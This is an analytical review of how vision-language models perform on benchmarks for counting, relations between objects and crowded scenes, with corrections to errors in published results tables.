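| | Counting people (992) | One person's attributes (108) | Counting vehicles (608) | One vehicle's attributes (352) |
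| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL-2 | 59.68% | 12.04% | 70.07% | 28.98% |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 55.44% | 7.41% | 62.01% | 20.45% |
| GPT-4o | 34.17% | 6.48% | 50.66% | 19.89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.37% | 8.33% | 50.99% | 11.93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.05% | 10.08% | 52.63% | 10.80% |

All five models did better on questions that depend on everyone in view than on those that depend on one person. But this isn't evidence that crowds are easy, just as the driving results aren't evidence that crowds cause failure.

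Counting questions often have widely spaced options, so a rough estimate rules some out. The options in one question are 84, 77, 11 and 59 cars, and in another they are 26, 80, 133 and 92 for the total of motorbikes and cars. Options seem to help the models in general. When Zhang and colleagues removed them from a sample of 50 questions per task across the benchmark, every model they tried did worse.

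Some counting questions also ask about objects that are not in the picture. One asks how many awning-tricycles (three-wheeled vehicles with a canopy) there are and offers 44, 98, 49 and 72. If the true count is zero, E is the right answer, so a model that overuses E will gain points on questions like this and lose them on attribute questions. This could explain much of the gap for the commercial models.

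Attribute questions require the model to find one person in a wide view and then identify something about them. Of the 29 models, 26 scored below chance on these questions. InternLM-XComposer2.5, an open model, answered one of 108 correctly, while random guessing would get about 22, yet it counted people correctly 46.98% of the time. Scores that far below chance again suggest that models were choosing E, perhaps because they couldn't find the person.

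There are exceptions here too. SliME-8B, an open model designed for high-resolution pictures, scored nearly the same on people's attributes (31.48%) and on counting people (34.48%). LLaVA-Next-72B scored 28.70% on attributes and only 15.32% on counting.

A further 300 questions ask for the combined number of different kinds of objects, such as cars plus motorbikes. InternVL-2 scored 51.67% and Claude 34.37%. GPT-4o scored 4%, or 12 right answers, although it scored 51% when counting vehicles and 34% when counting people. Simple addition is unlikely to be that hard for GPT-4o, and random guessing would have produced about 60 right answers.

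### Errors in the published tables

The individual subtask scores are safer to reuse than the averages, some of which are wrong or inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues define "Avg-C" as the plain average over subtasks, but in their table of driving perception results it is the average of two columns, identification and the overall driving score. Claude's Avg-C is printed as 49.72, but its seven subtask scores average 35.29. InternVL-2's is printed as 41.07, but the correct average is 34.47. The printed figures therefore put Claude nearly nine points ahead of InternVL-2, when the correct gap is less than one point.

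The monitoring table has a similar but smaller error. Its perception "Avg-C" includes the overall score as if it were a sixth subtask, which gives InternVL-2 41.62 instead of 39.30.

The monitoring reasoning scores of the commercial models are harder to correct. GPT-4o scores 36.51% in the reasoning summary table but 19.42% in the detailed monitoring table. The lower figure is the unweighted average of the three subtask scores. Weighting them by number of questions, as the paper says it does, gives about 13%. Claude's figures are 41.79% and 32.25%, and its weighted average is about 33%. The subtask scores don't explain the higher figure for either model.

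InternVL-2's monitoring scores in the Chinese version match its English ones to the second decimal place. The Chinese scores for the perception subtasks can't be right, because each subtask has 100 questions, which makes a score of 70.07% impossible. Someone probably copied the English row by mistake.

### Scores since 2024

Newer results exist, but they give totals or averages for a whole domain, not separate scores for one pedestrian and several. The leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues maintain has entries up to February 2025:

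| Model | Date of entry | Driving perception | Monitoring perception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | August 2024 | 40.77% | 32.19% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | September 2024 | 34.62% | 37.30% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | September 2024 | 45.77% | 40.26% |
| Awaker2.5-VL | November 2024 | 45.38% | 39.48% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | December 2024 | 37.35% | 40.21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | February 2025 | 28.83% | 38.52% |

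Progress was uneven in this period. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat its predecessor at reading text and diagrams but did almost six points worse on driving.

In November 2024 the researchers released a smaller version, MME-RealWorld-Lite, with up to 50 questions per task, according to its page on Hugging Face. A score of 30% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the Lite version could show only very large differences between scores on questions about one pedestrian and questions about several.

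The Lite results raise doubt about GPT-4o's original scores. Zhang and colleagues report 37.4% for it on the Lite driving perception questions, compared with 22.43% on the full set. Lite gives every subtask equal weight, but that explains little of the gap, because GPT-4o's equally weighted average on the full set is only 24.82%. The Lite sample doesn't seem much easier either, since Qwen2-VL scored 36.0% on it and averages 34.91% on the full set with equal weights. OpenAI may have updated the model between the tests, or the settings may have differed. Either way, GPT-4o's 10% on questions about several pedestrians may not hold for later versions.

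Total scores on MME-RealWorld Lite rose in 2026. *Beyond the Eye* (2026) reports 52.3% for its model BEE, compared with 44.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with larger gains in monitoring and driving than in other areas. Wizwand's *Multimodal Perception and Reasoning on MME-RealWorld Lite*, a page that collects published results, lists 59.87% for SCOLAR-7B in May 2026, but breaks the score down only into perception and reasoning.

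*Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) reports that its model, EGVOR, improved on its baseline by 14.9% in driving perception and 21.1% in monitoring perception. The paper attributes these gains to training data that, like the two domains, contain tiny objects and complex movement. This is consistent with the idea that object size affects performance, but the results are given only by domain, so the gains could come from any subtask.

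Models built for robots and cars have scored much higher. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) and *ME-VLM* (2026) both use MME-RealWorld, presumably its driving questions, as a driving benchmark. After adaptation to driving tasks, ME-VLM scored 68.5, just behind RynnBrain 1.1 at 69.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41% on driving perception in the 2024 results, though the two sets of scores may not cover the same questions.

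Even so, a high total score doesn't show that a model can answer questions about groups of pedestrians. These make up 492 of the 3,660 driving perception questions, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still score 87%. General-purpose models have also improved, and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% on a different driving test in *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026). The scores of 10% to 17% on questions about several pedestrians come from 2024 models, so they don't show that current models fail the same questions.

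## MMT-Bench and the testing of relations between objects

MME-RealWorld's relation questions are about how one road user should react to another, so a model can identify both correctly and still choose the wrong answer. Other benchmarks test more directly how two objects are related, such as who is holding what or who is walking with whom. Many of them start from a scene graph, which describes a scene as objects (nodes) and the relations between them (edges).

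Suppose the street crossing has five things in it: a woman, a man, a dog, a car and the crossing itself. A scene graph might contain these four edges:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| woman | walking with | man |
| woman | holding the lead of | dog |
| dog | on | crossing |
| car | waiting at | crossing |

Most edges have a direction. For example, the edge for holding the lead runs from the woman to the dog. Nodes can also have attributes, such as the colour of the woman's coat. The five objects form ten pairs, but the graph includes only four of them. The man may also be standing to the left of the car, but the annotator didn't record that.

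### From a graph to a question

The simplest way to make a multiple-choice question is to take one row and hide its relation. The question might ask how the car relates to the crossing, with the options "waiting at", "driving over", "parked beside" and "turning away from". It involves only two entities, however many other people and cars are in the picture.

A designer can also offer four complete scene graphs and ask which one fits the image. As with other multiple-choice questions, the model only has to check what differs between the options, so the task is easier than it looks.

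Some questions involve several relations. To answer "Who is walking with the person holding the dog's lead?", a model has to identify who is holding the lead and then who is walking with that person. If it judges each relation correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both right 81% of the time.

In the most demanding version, the model gets a picture and has to produce the whole graph. It must find and name every object and write out the relations, with no answer options to choose from. A model that misses an object also misses that object's relations, so overlooking the woman loses two of the four edges even if everything else is correct.

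### Scoring a whole graph

The usual score is recall, the share of annotated relations that the model finds. *Open World Scene Graph Generation using Vision Language Models* (2025) uses the standard version, which counts only the model's K highest-ranked relations:

Recall@K = (annotated relations among the model's top K) / (all annotated relations).

A model that finds three of the four relations at the crossing has a recall of 75%.

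Common relations can dominate recall. Suppose a dataset has 90 cases of "on" and 10 of "holding", and a model finds every "on" but no "holding". Its recall is 90%, but its mean recall, the average of its recall on each type of relation, is 50%.

The choice of K matters more in crowded scenes. *SGG-R3* (2026) sets K at 100 and tests models on two standard datasets, Visual Genome and Panoptic Scene Graph, without telling them where the objects are. Counting each direction separately, ten objects form 90 pairs, so a model could suggest a relation for every pair, but with twenty objects it would have to choose among 380. Recall could therefore fall in scenes with more objects even if the model judged each pair equally well.

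Recall also doesn't penalize wrong guesses. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) points out that this suits older detectors, which rank their relations by confidence, better than vision-language models, which write out a graph as text and can raise their recall by adding unsupported relations. It reports precision as well, meaning the share of the model's relations that are right, and F1, which combines the two:

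F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that lists 40 relations for the crossing, including the four annotated ones, has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10% and an F1 of 18%. A model that lists four relations and gets three right scores 75% on all three measures.

Precision is also flawed, because it counts a true relation as a mistake if the annotators left it out. These omissions are probably very common. *Scene Graph Thinking* (2026) checked 1,000 machine-made graphs with Gemini 3 Pro. The graphs averaged 22 nodes and 26 edges. Since 22 objects form 231 pairs, the graphs recorded a relation for at most about one pair in nine. The paper doesn't measure how many objects the graphs missed, because listing everything in a picture would be too much work.

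The same check found 94.5% of the nodes and 92.9% of the edges correct. At that edge accuracy, if errors were independent, only about 14% of graphs with 26 edges would have every edge right. The researchers filtered the data further before using it, and people who checked a random sample of the filtered data found errors in less than 1%.

The contents of a scene graph also depend on its purpose. *RGraph-Eval* (2026), which uses scene graphs to judge videos of robots, keeps mainly the relations that matter for the robot's task, such as the robot holding a plate. Two other methods it compares include many general spatial relations between visible objects. Recall can also be calculated in different ways on the same data. *SGR3 Model* (2026), on scene graphs of 3D spaces, reports it both as a share of all annotated pairs and as a share of the pairs a set of rules selected beforehand. Recall figures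 from different papers are therefore hard to compare. An average over all scenes also can't show whether large scenes are harder.

Splitting up the task can keep each judgement small. *Open World Scene Graph Generation using Vision Language Models* selects pairs of objects, then asks a vision-language model for the relation within each pair. Each question involves only two objects, but a crowded scene needs many more questions.

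### MMT-Bench's questions about relations and counting

Relations between objects are a small part of MMT-Bench, a very broad test. Ying, Meng and colleagues (2024) collected 31,325 multiple-choice questions in 162 subtasks, from recognising rocks to navigating phone apps. They searched for public datasets that fitted each subtask, converted them to one format, and used hand-written rules or ChatGPT to produce questions with up to eight options. They limited subtasks to 200 randomly chosen questions each, although one counting subtask has 800.

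Of the 30 models tested on MMT-Bench, the best was InternVL-Chat-V1.2, an open model that answered 63.4% of the questions correctly overall, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4V (62.0%) and Google's Gemini Pro Vision (61.6%). The table shows scores on the subtasks that test relations and counting, with the score for random guessing in the last column.

| | InternVL-Chat | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Random guesses |
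| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social relation | 70.5% | 58.3% | 48.0% | 52.5% | 25.5% |
| Human–object interaction | 86.5% | 73.2% | 77.0% | 73.5% | 22.0% |
| Interaction between people | 74.0% | 70.0% | 79.5% | 69.0% | 29.0% |
| Scene graph recognition | 19.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Counting with marks on the picture | 37.0% | 30.0% | 40.5% | 33.5% | 28.0% |
| Counting by category | 75.5% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
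| Counting crowds | 56.0% | 38.3% | 52.0% | 60.5% | 24.5% |
| Counting by reasoning | 78.0% | 64.4% | 64.5% | 62.0% | 23.0% |

The table above gives different figures for InternVL-Chat and GPT-4V from those in the paper's appendix, because it corrects an error there. In these subtasks, the appendix has the rows for ten of the 30 models shifted one column to the left. For example, it gives InternVL-Chat 40.2% on interaction between people. That score is impossible with 200 questions, since each answer is worth half a percentage point, but it fits 51 right answers out of 127 in the science subtask that comes next.

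The mistake also affects the paper's summary table, which gives Claude 3 Haiku 59.5% on a set of abstract pattern puzzles, though its real score seems to be 15.5%. The table gives LLaVA-Next-7B an average of 49.0% for relations, but its four scores average 56.1% once they are in the right columns. GPT-4V's scores are uncertain for another reason. The model refused about 10% of the benchmark's questions, and some of its scores, such as 73.2%, don't correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 200, perhaps because the researchers left out some of the refused questions.

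All four models did far better than chance on the first three subtasks in the table. In these, a box or other mark on the picture shows which people or objects the question is about, so the model doesn't have to search a crowd for them. Models from early 2024 could often name the relation between a marked pair. This makes it less likely that relations are the main difficulty in MME-RealWorld's questions about two road users, where no model in the comparison did better than giving the same answer every time.

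On scene graph recognition, by contrast, none of the 30 models scored above 50%. Random guessing scored 57% and always choosing the most frequent answer scored 52%, so the questions probably have two options. The options in MMT-Bench's relation questions are nearly always single words, so models aren't choosing between whole graphs, despite the subtask's name.

These low scores are poor evidence that the models can't recognise relations. The open model XComposer2-7B got 15 of the 200 questions right, or 7.5%. Each question had two options, so reversing all the model's answers would give a score of 92.5%. The model was clearly using something in the questions or pictures. Reversing the answers of InternVL-Chat, the best model overall, would give 80.5%.

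Many answers in the key may be wrong, or the options marked wrong may often be true as well. For example, a person can be both "on" a crossing and "walking across" it. If the annotator wrote "on", a model that prefers the more specific "walking across" is marked wrong.

The counting results are easier to interpret, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of objects either. InternVL-Chat, GPT-4V and Gemini all scored 16 to 30 points lower on counting crowds than on counting by category, while LLaVA-1.5-13B scored only four points lower. As in MME-RealWorld, object size, overlap and the spacing of the answer options could also affect the scores, and MMT-Bench reports only one score for crowds of all sizes.

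Counting with marks drawn on the picture was the hardest of the four counting subtasks for all four models. GPT-4V scored 30%, which is too close to the 28% expected from guessing to be considered better. The low scores may have little to do with counting. When Ying and colleagues gave the location of a box as text instead of drawing it on the picture, models generally did better across 14 subtasks. The researchers attribute the weaker results with drawn boxes mainly to a lack of training examples with drawn marks.

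### One object against several in MMT-Bench

Two other comparisons in MMT-Bench seem to bear on entity count. They point in opposite directions.

| | InternVL-Chat | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caption for one marked object | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| Caption for several marked objects | 91.0% | 90.5% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| Traffic signs | 67.5% | 81.0% | 74.5% | 62.0% |
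| Traffic participants | 57.5% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 51.5% |

Choosing a caption for several marked objects was no harder than choosing one for a single object. GPT-4V scored 10.5 points higher with several objects. If each subtask has 200 questions, sampling error is about seven points either way, which is too small to explain that gap. Of the 27 models with the highest overall scores, 26 did better with several objects.

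A wrong caption about several objects contains more details that could be wrong, and the model needs to notice only one error to reject it. This is a more likely reason for the higher scores than more objects being easier to describe.

The driving questions suggest the opposite. All 27 models scored lower on traffic participants, meaning road users such as cars and pedestrians, than on traffic signs, and GPT-4V scored 20 points lower. But the two subtasks also ask about different kinds of object. Signs are flat, have a standard design and are made to be legible from a moving car, while pedestrians and vehicles vary in appearance, move and hide one another. The gap could be just as large if every picture contained only one sign or one pedestrian.

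Neither comparison isolates entity count. MMT-Bench's purpose is breadth, and its subtasks come from different datasets with different pictures and wording.

### Comparing objects in MMComposition

*MMCOMPOSITION* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is a more focused benchmark, with separate scores for recognising objects, judging relations and counting. It tested 54 models on 4,342 questions about combinations of objects, attributes and relations. The best model, InternVL2-40B, scored 67.95%, compared with 90.31% for the best human expert and 30.15% for random guessing.

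| | InternVL2-40B | Qwen2-VL-72B | GPT-4o | Random guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceiving objects | 77.7% | 51.8% | 59.0% | 23.6% |
| Perceiving relations | 72.5% | 62.5% | 66.8% | 25.9% |
| Reasoning about relations | 69.2% | 71.5% | 61.1% | 35.6% |
| Interaction between objects | 65.9% | 70.1% | 75.0% | 47.7% |
| Perceiving number | 45.2% | 52.5% | 37.9% | 21.8% |
| Reasoning about number | 84.5% | 84.5% | 62.0% | 38.5% |
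| Spotting differences | 31.1% | 45.2% | 32.4% | 29.5% |

Raw scores can be misleading because chance levels differ so much. InternVL2-40B's raw scores for perceiving relations and for interaction between objects are less than seven points apart, but after correction for guessing they are 63% and 35%. GPT-4o's corrected scores are 55% and 52%, so questions about interacting objects were not much harder for that model.

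Relations weren't consistently harder to perceive than objects. Qwen2-VL-72B and GPT-4o did better on relations, even though a relation involves at least two objects. If the number of entities were the main source of difficulty, the opposite result would be more likely. But the comparison is loose, because the questions come from different datasets, and a question about one object may require the model to find it among dozens.

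Spotting differences requires the closest comparison, because the model has to match objects across two pictures. InternVL2-40B and GPT-4o did hardly better than chance on this task. Hua and colleagues put the two pictures side by side in one image. If a model shrinks that image to fit its input, each picture loses detail, and a small difference may disappear.

Image size seems to matter in this benchmark. LLaVA-HR-13B, which accepts images 1,024 pixels wide, scored 46.0% overall, while LLaVA-1.5-13B, which accepts 336 pixels, scored 36.1%. Both pass 576 visual tokens to the language model. But more pixels didn't always help: in the ConvLLaVA family, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 47.3% when the resolution went from 768 to 1,024 pixels, then fell to 45.5% at 1,536. Hua and colleagues think that shrinking large images also lowered GPT-4o's score, and count 889 examples large enough to be shrunk.

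Some questions have more than one right answer, which brings in another scoring rule. The model sees four captions, of which one to four are true, and has to select all the true ones. If A is the set of true captions and P the set the model selects, its score is

- 1 if P = A,
- |P| / |A| if it selects only true captions but misses some,
- 0 if it selects any false caption.

This rule is stricter than ordinary partial credit but more lenient than all-correct scoring. When three captions are true, a model that selects two of them gets two thirds of a point, but it gets nothing if it also selects a false one, so the rule rewards caution. If questions with one, two, three and four true captions are equally common, a model that always selects a single true caption averages 52%. GPT-4o scored 54.7% on these questions and Qwen2-VL-72B scored 69.6%. A score in the fifties could come from a model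 that recognises many true captions but sometimes adds a false one, or from a model that selects only the caption it is surest of.

The overall scores are low partly because of how the questions were chosen. Hua and colleagues ran six models on the questions, sorted them by how many models answered correctly, and used the results to set the mix of easy and hard questions. The gap between models and people may therefore be larger here than on ordinary questions about relations. The models are also from 2024.

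### People interacting in film scenes

In *Comparing Visual Reasoning in Humans and AI* (2021), Murlidaran, Wang and Eckstein asked people and models to describe complex social scenes in a sentence. They found that models agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another. More recent models have done very well at describing what people in a picture are doing together.

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, repeated the comparison with models from 2017 to 2025. Their Complex Social Behavior dataset contains 100 film frames, which research assistants chose because understanding them requires reasoning about social interaction or complex behaviour. For comparison, the researchers drew 100 ordinary photographs at random from MS-COCO, a widely used collection in which any people are mostly doing simple things such as walking or sitting.

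Twenty people described each picture, and another 50 voted on the best descriptions. The winner became the reference. The researchers converted each description into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close a model's description was to the reference. They scored the four best and four worst of the remaining human descriptions the same way.

The four older models, which predate general-purpose assistants, did worse on the film frames than the lowest-ranked human descriptions. The five newer ones, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the top-ranked human descriptions and did about equally well on film frames and ordinary photographs. The newer models also came close to people on 100 similar pictures that had never been online, so familiarity with the films probably doesn't explain their results.

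When a newer model's description left out an important object, Murlidaran and Eckstein also asked the model follow-up questions to find out whether it had failed to detect the object, mistaken it for something else, or recognised it without mentioning it. All three errors were rare in the newer models, as were invented objects.

The remaining difference was that models still sometimes relied on different parts of an image than people did. The researchers tested this by covering about a third of the image at a time and measuring how much the descriptions changed. Relying on different regions went with a smaller loss of accuracy than the other errors did. Average similarity to the reference was 0.71 for descriptions without errors, 0.56 when the model relied on different regions, and about 0.4 when it missed or misidentified an object.

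These results are good evidence that current models can understand scenes with several interacting people, but weaker evidence that they can tell many people apart. The models had to give a one-sentence best guess of what was happening and leave out objects that didn't help to explain it. For a picture of a burning town, the human-written reference mentions people fleeing and one woman looking back. A model can match that by recognising a crowd and one person in it, without working out what each of the others is doing.

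The measure may also miss mix-ups between people. One frame shows a boy yelping as a laughing nurse gives him an injection. A description that had the nurse yelping and the boy holding the needle would use nearly the same words, and might still be rated fairly similar to the reference. The researchers checked the measure against human ratings and found good agreement, but they used descriptions from three of the older models, which often missed the point of a scene. The dataset also has no breakdown by the number of people in the frame, so researchers can't use it to tell whether descriptions get worse as that number rises.

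## Counting and finding objects in crowded pictures

A model can describe a crowd correctly in one sentence without telling everyone apart, but it can't count the crowd exactly that way unless it gets lucky. Researchers have also tested counting over a wide range of numbers, which makes it easier to see how errors grow as the count rises. MME-RealWorld's counting questions were multiple-choice, but in most of the tests below the models had to produce the number themselves.

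### How a model can arrive at a number

A model asked how many pedestrians are at a crossing can estimate from the whole image, as a person might glance at a crowd and say "about forty", or it can list the pedestrians one by one and count the entries. It can also answer a counting question by giving a typical number, such as four for a dog's legs, without checking the picture.

These methods fail in different ways. Estimating usually gives a number close to the truth, but the error tends to grow with the number of people. Listing each person gives the exact number unless the model skips someone or lists them twice. Answering with a typical number works for ordinary pictures but fails for unusual ones, even if they contain only a few objects.

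A model's written reasoning sometimes shows how it counted, which a number alone doesn't. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model from August 2026, to count 80 to 200 black dots step by step. In 6 of the 30 replies, the model tallied the dots row by row, and all six answers were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added up the estimates. Eight of these 24 answers were exact, and on average the 24 were too low by 7.2 dots. In half the pictures the dots were in nearly regular rows, which probably made them easier to tally, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

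Asking for only a number doesn't guarantee a quick estimate either. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used about 480 tokens of hidden reasoning before answering, and over 3,000 when there were 150 dots.

### Close, but never exact

Exact accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model gives exactly the right number. The other common measures reflect how far off the answers are. If yᵢ is the true count in picture i, ŷᵢ the model's answer and N the number of pictures, then

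mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

mean relative error = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / yᵢ.

Here are two invented models counting people in three pictures:

| | 20 people | 50 people | 100 people | Exact accuracy | Mean absolute error | Mean relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 19 | 51 | 98 | 0% | 1.3 | 3% |
| Model B | 20 | 50 | 40 | 67% | 20 | 20% |

Model A never gives the right number, but it would be the better choice for estimating the size of a crowd.

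A change can also improve one measure while worsening another. Jia and colleagues gave models a tool for drawing a numbered tag on each object. With it, Qwen3-VL-32B's exact accuracy on pictures of up to 60 dots rose from 60.7% to 68.0%. But its mean absolute error also rose, from 1.6 to 17.5, because the model sometimes kept producing coordinates long after it should have stopped.

### One kind of shape or several

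*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on drawings of triangles, squares and circles. The shapes were all the same size and never overlapped. Each drawing contained one, two or three kinds of shape, with 1 to 20 of each, and the model had to count each kind separately. The table shows the share of counts that five of the models got exactly right, with 200 drawings per column.

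| | One kind | Two kinds | Three kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 54% | 30% |
| GLM 4.5V | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 39% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 21% | 22% |

Even the best model miscounted 40% of the drawings with only one kind of shape, too many to support the paper's conclusion that models count reliably in such cases. The paper also concludes that models fail when there are several kinds.

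The decline from left to right may come from the growing number of shapes rather than the mixing of kinds. With 1 to 20 shapes of each kind, a drawing averages about 10 shapes with one kind, 21 with two and 31 with three. The canvas stays the same size, so the drawings also become denser. A cleaner test would keep the total at, say, 20 shapes and change only the number of kinds.

Most of the mistakes were small. Qwen2.5 72B's relative error rose from 4% with one kind of object to 7% with three, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 4% to 13%. The paper doesn't give results by true count, so despite its title, it doesn't show whether anything special happens near 20 objects.

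### General models against specialised counters

*Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mi and colleagues, 2025) compared four general-purpose models with three programs built for counting, using pictures with at most 40 objects. Some pictures came from FSC-147, a widely used set of photographs of groups of similar things, such as apples or logs. Others came from SolidCount, a set the researchers made by rendering 8 to 40 simple solids per picture, with little overlap.

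They tried three prompts. The first asked only for a number, the second asked the model to give each object its own label and then count, and the third asked it to draw a box around each object, label it and then count. The table shows each vision-language model's results with its best prompt, except for Qwen3-VL, which couldn't follow the longer instructions.

| | FSC-147: mean absolute error | FSC-147: exact accuracy | SolidCount: mean absolute error | SolidCount: exact accuracy |
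| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.43 | 51% | 0.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.39 | 21% | 0.64 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 3.46 | 20% | 2.07 | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 3.66 | 23% | 1.67 | 30% |
| T2ICount (specialised) | 3.66 | 38% | 67.53 | 3% |
| TFOC (specialised) | 7.78 | 14% | 192.05 | 3% |
| PseCo (specialised) | 31.77 | 1% | 253.85 | 6% |

On the photographs, all four general models were at least as close to the true count on average as the best specialised counter. But T2ICount gave the exact number more often than Claude, GPT-5 or Qwen3-VL, so its wrong answers must have been further off on average.

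The specialised counters did very badly on SolidCount, partly because half the pictures had a checkerboard background and the counters treated its squares as objects. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to them. When Hou and colleagues tuned PseCo's adjustable confidence threshold on separate images, its error on those images was 3.7 for FSC-147 and 6.28 for SolidCount. They left these figures out of the main comparison because users don't always have images to tune on. Still, *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026) also found lower average errors for GPT-5 than for four other specialised counters.

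The general models were much less reliable in complicated scenes. On a third set of photographs, FSCD-LVIS, none gave the exact number more than 4% of the time, and their average errors ranged from 14 to 18 objects. Some of this is due to problems in the dataset. Hou and colleagues found many doubtful annotations, including objects cut off by the edge of the picture and categories such as logs, where it is unclear what counts as one object. Low scores on this set are therefore weak evidence that models can't count.

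The average error of the vision-language models grew by 0.24 to 0.32 for each additional object in FSC-147 photographs, but by 0.06 to 0.20 in SolidCount pictures, where every object is in full view.

Variety made counting easier on SolidCount. Averaged over the three prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact accuracy was 53% when all the solids had the same shape and 70% when the shapes were mixed. Mixed colours also helped Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL. This seems to contradict the results with triangles, squares and circles, but SolidCount requires only one total, so a model doesn't have to sort the shapes as it would to count each kind separately. Differences between the objects may also help it avoid skipping one or counting it twice.

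### Counts drawn from memory

A model that gives perfect counts for familiar pictures may not be counting. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* with VLMBias, a benchmark of familiar things with a small change, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas shoe with four stripes. They ran it on five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

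On the unmodified pictures, every model identified the subject and gave the right count every time. The results for the altered pictures, averaged over the five models, were very different:

| What the models had to count | Exact accuracy | Answers that matched the usual number or pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legs of an animal with one extra | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Parts of a logo | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Stars or stripes of a flag | 9.3% | 88.9% |
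| Pieces on a chessboard | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows or columns of a game board | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% |

Vo and colleagues report an average of 17.05%, but this also includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51%. The average for the six counting tasks alone is 11.4%.

The number of objects can't explain the results for animals, because three legs on a bird are well within the range in which models count dots almost perfectly. A simple classifier trained on the output of vision encoders reached 95% on the leg-counting task, so the information about the legs was present in that output and was probably lost or overridden later.

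Removing the background, or changing it to make the subject less recognisable, raised the average accuracy from 17% to 38% and reduced the share of answers that matched the usual number from 76% to 35%. This supports the idea that models recognise the subject and answer from memory, although a closer crop could also have made the parts easier to see.

The patterned grids are the most relevant test for crowded scenes, because the models could not answer from memory. Vo and colleagues made grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell and asked about it. More than half of the wrong answers matched the number the pattern predicted. A model might make the same mistake when counting cars in a car park where every row but one is full.

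These models are now old. Vo and colleagues report similar behaviour for GPT-5 and Grok 4 but give no results for later models. The benchmark is also deliberately built around cases where relying on memory gives the wrong answer. A model has no memorised count of the pedestrians at a particular crossing, so recall is unlikely to be the main source of error in ordinary street scenes.

### Directing attention to the objects

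If models miscount because they attend to the wrong parts of a picture, directing their attention to the right parts should help. Sengupta and colleagues tried this by changing the attention weights in two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL. When a model writes its answer, each layer of the language model gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Tokens with larger weights influence the answer more.

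The researchers used a separate program, SAM 3, to outline the objects. They doubled the weight of every visual token whose patch was at least about 10% covered by an object, halved the weights of the other visual tokens, and rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. They did this in the early, middle or late layers. The table gives exact accuracy on drawn objects with textured backgrounds and on a sample of FSC-147 photographs.

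| Layers changed | Qwen3-VL-8B, drawings | Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | Kimi-VL, drawings | Kimi-VL, photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 22% | 32% | 16% |
| Early | 36% | 20% | 29% | 18% |
| Middle | 10% | 12% | 24% | 16% |
| Late | 35% | 26% | 30% | 14% |

Changing the late layers helped Qwen3-VL-8B a little on both sets but made Kimi-VL slightly worse. Judging by the percentages, the sample contained only about 50 photographs, so the rise from 22% to 26% may come from two pictures. Changing the middle layers lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's scores far more than any version raised them.

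The models effectively received a map of where the objects were, and still miscounted most of the pictures. This makes it less likely that misdirected attention is their main problem. Sengupta and colleagues also found that attention followed much the same pattern in pictures with fewer than 10 objects as in those with more than 30, although the errors were much larger in the fuller pictures. But the intervention is crude, because it makes all the objects more prominent together without separating them from each other.

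### VisualOverload's crowded paintings

*VisualOverload* (Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests counting and other skills with 2,720 questions about 150 paintings full of figures and small events, most of them at about 4K resolution. Many of the questions require finding one thing in the crowd, such as the flag of the leftmost ship. Of the 37 models tested, OpenAI's o3 did best overall, with 69.5%.

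| | o3 | InternVL3-38B | Best of the 37 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The scene as a whole | 94.7% | 92.2% | 94.7% |
| What someone is doing | 74.0% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| The colour of something | 69.8% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Counting | 36.7% | 35.4% | 41.7% |

Models from 2025 could often find and describe one figure in a crowded painting, but they usually miscounted. The question formats exaggerate this gap, because questions about activities and colours had four answer options, while counting questions had none. Correcting for guessing lowers o3's score on activities from 74.0% to 65.3%, which is still far above its counting score.

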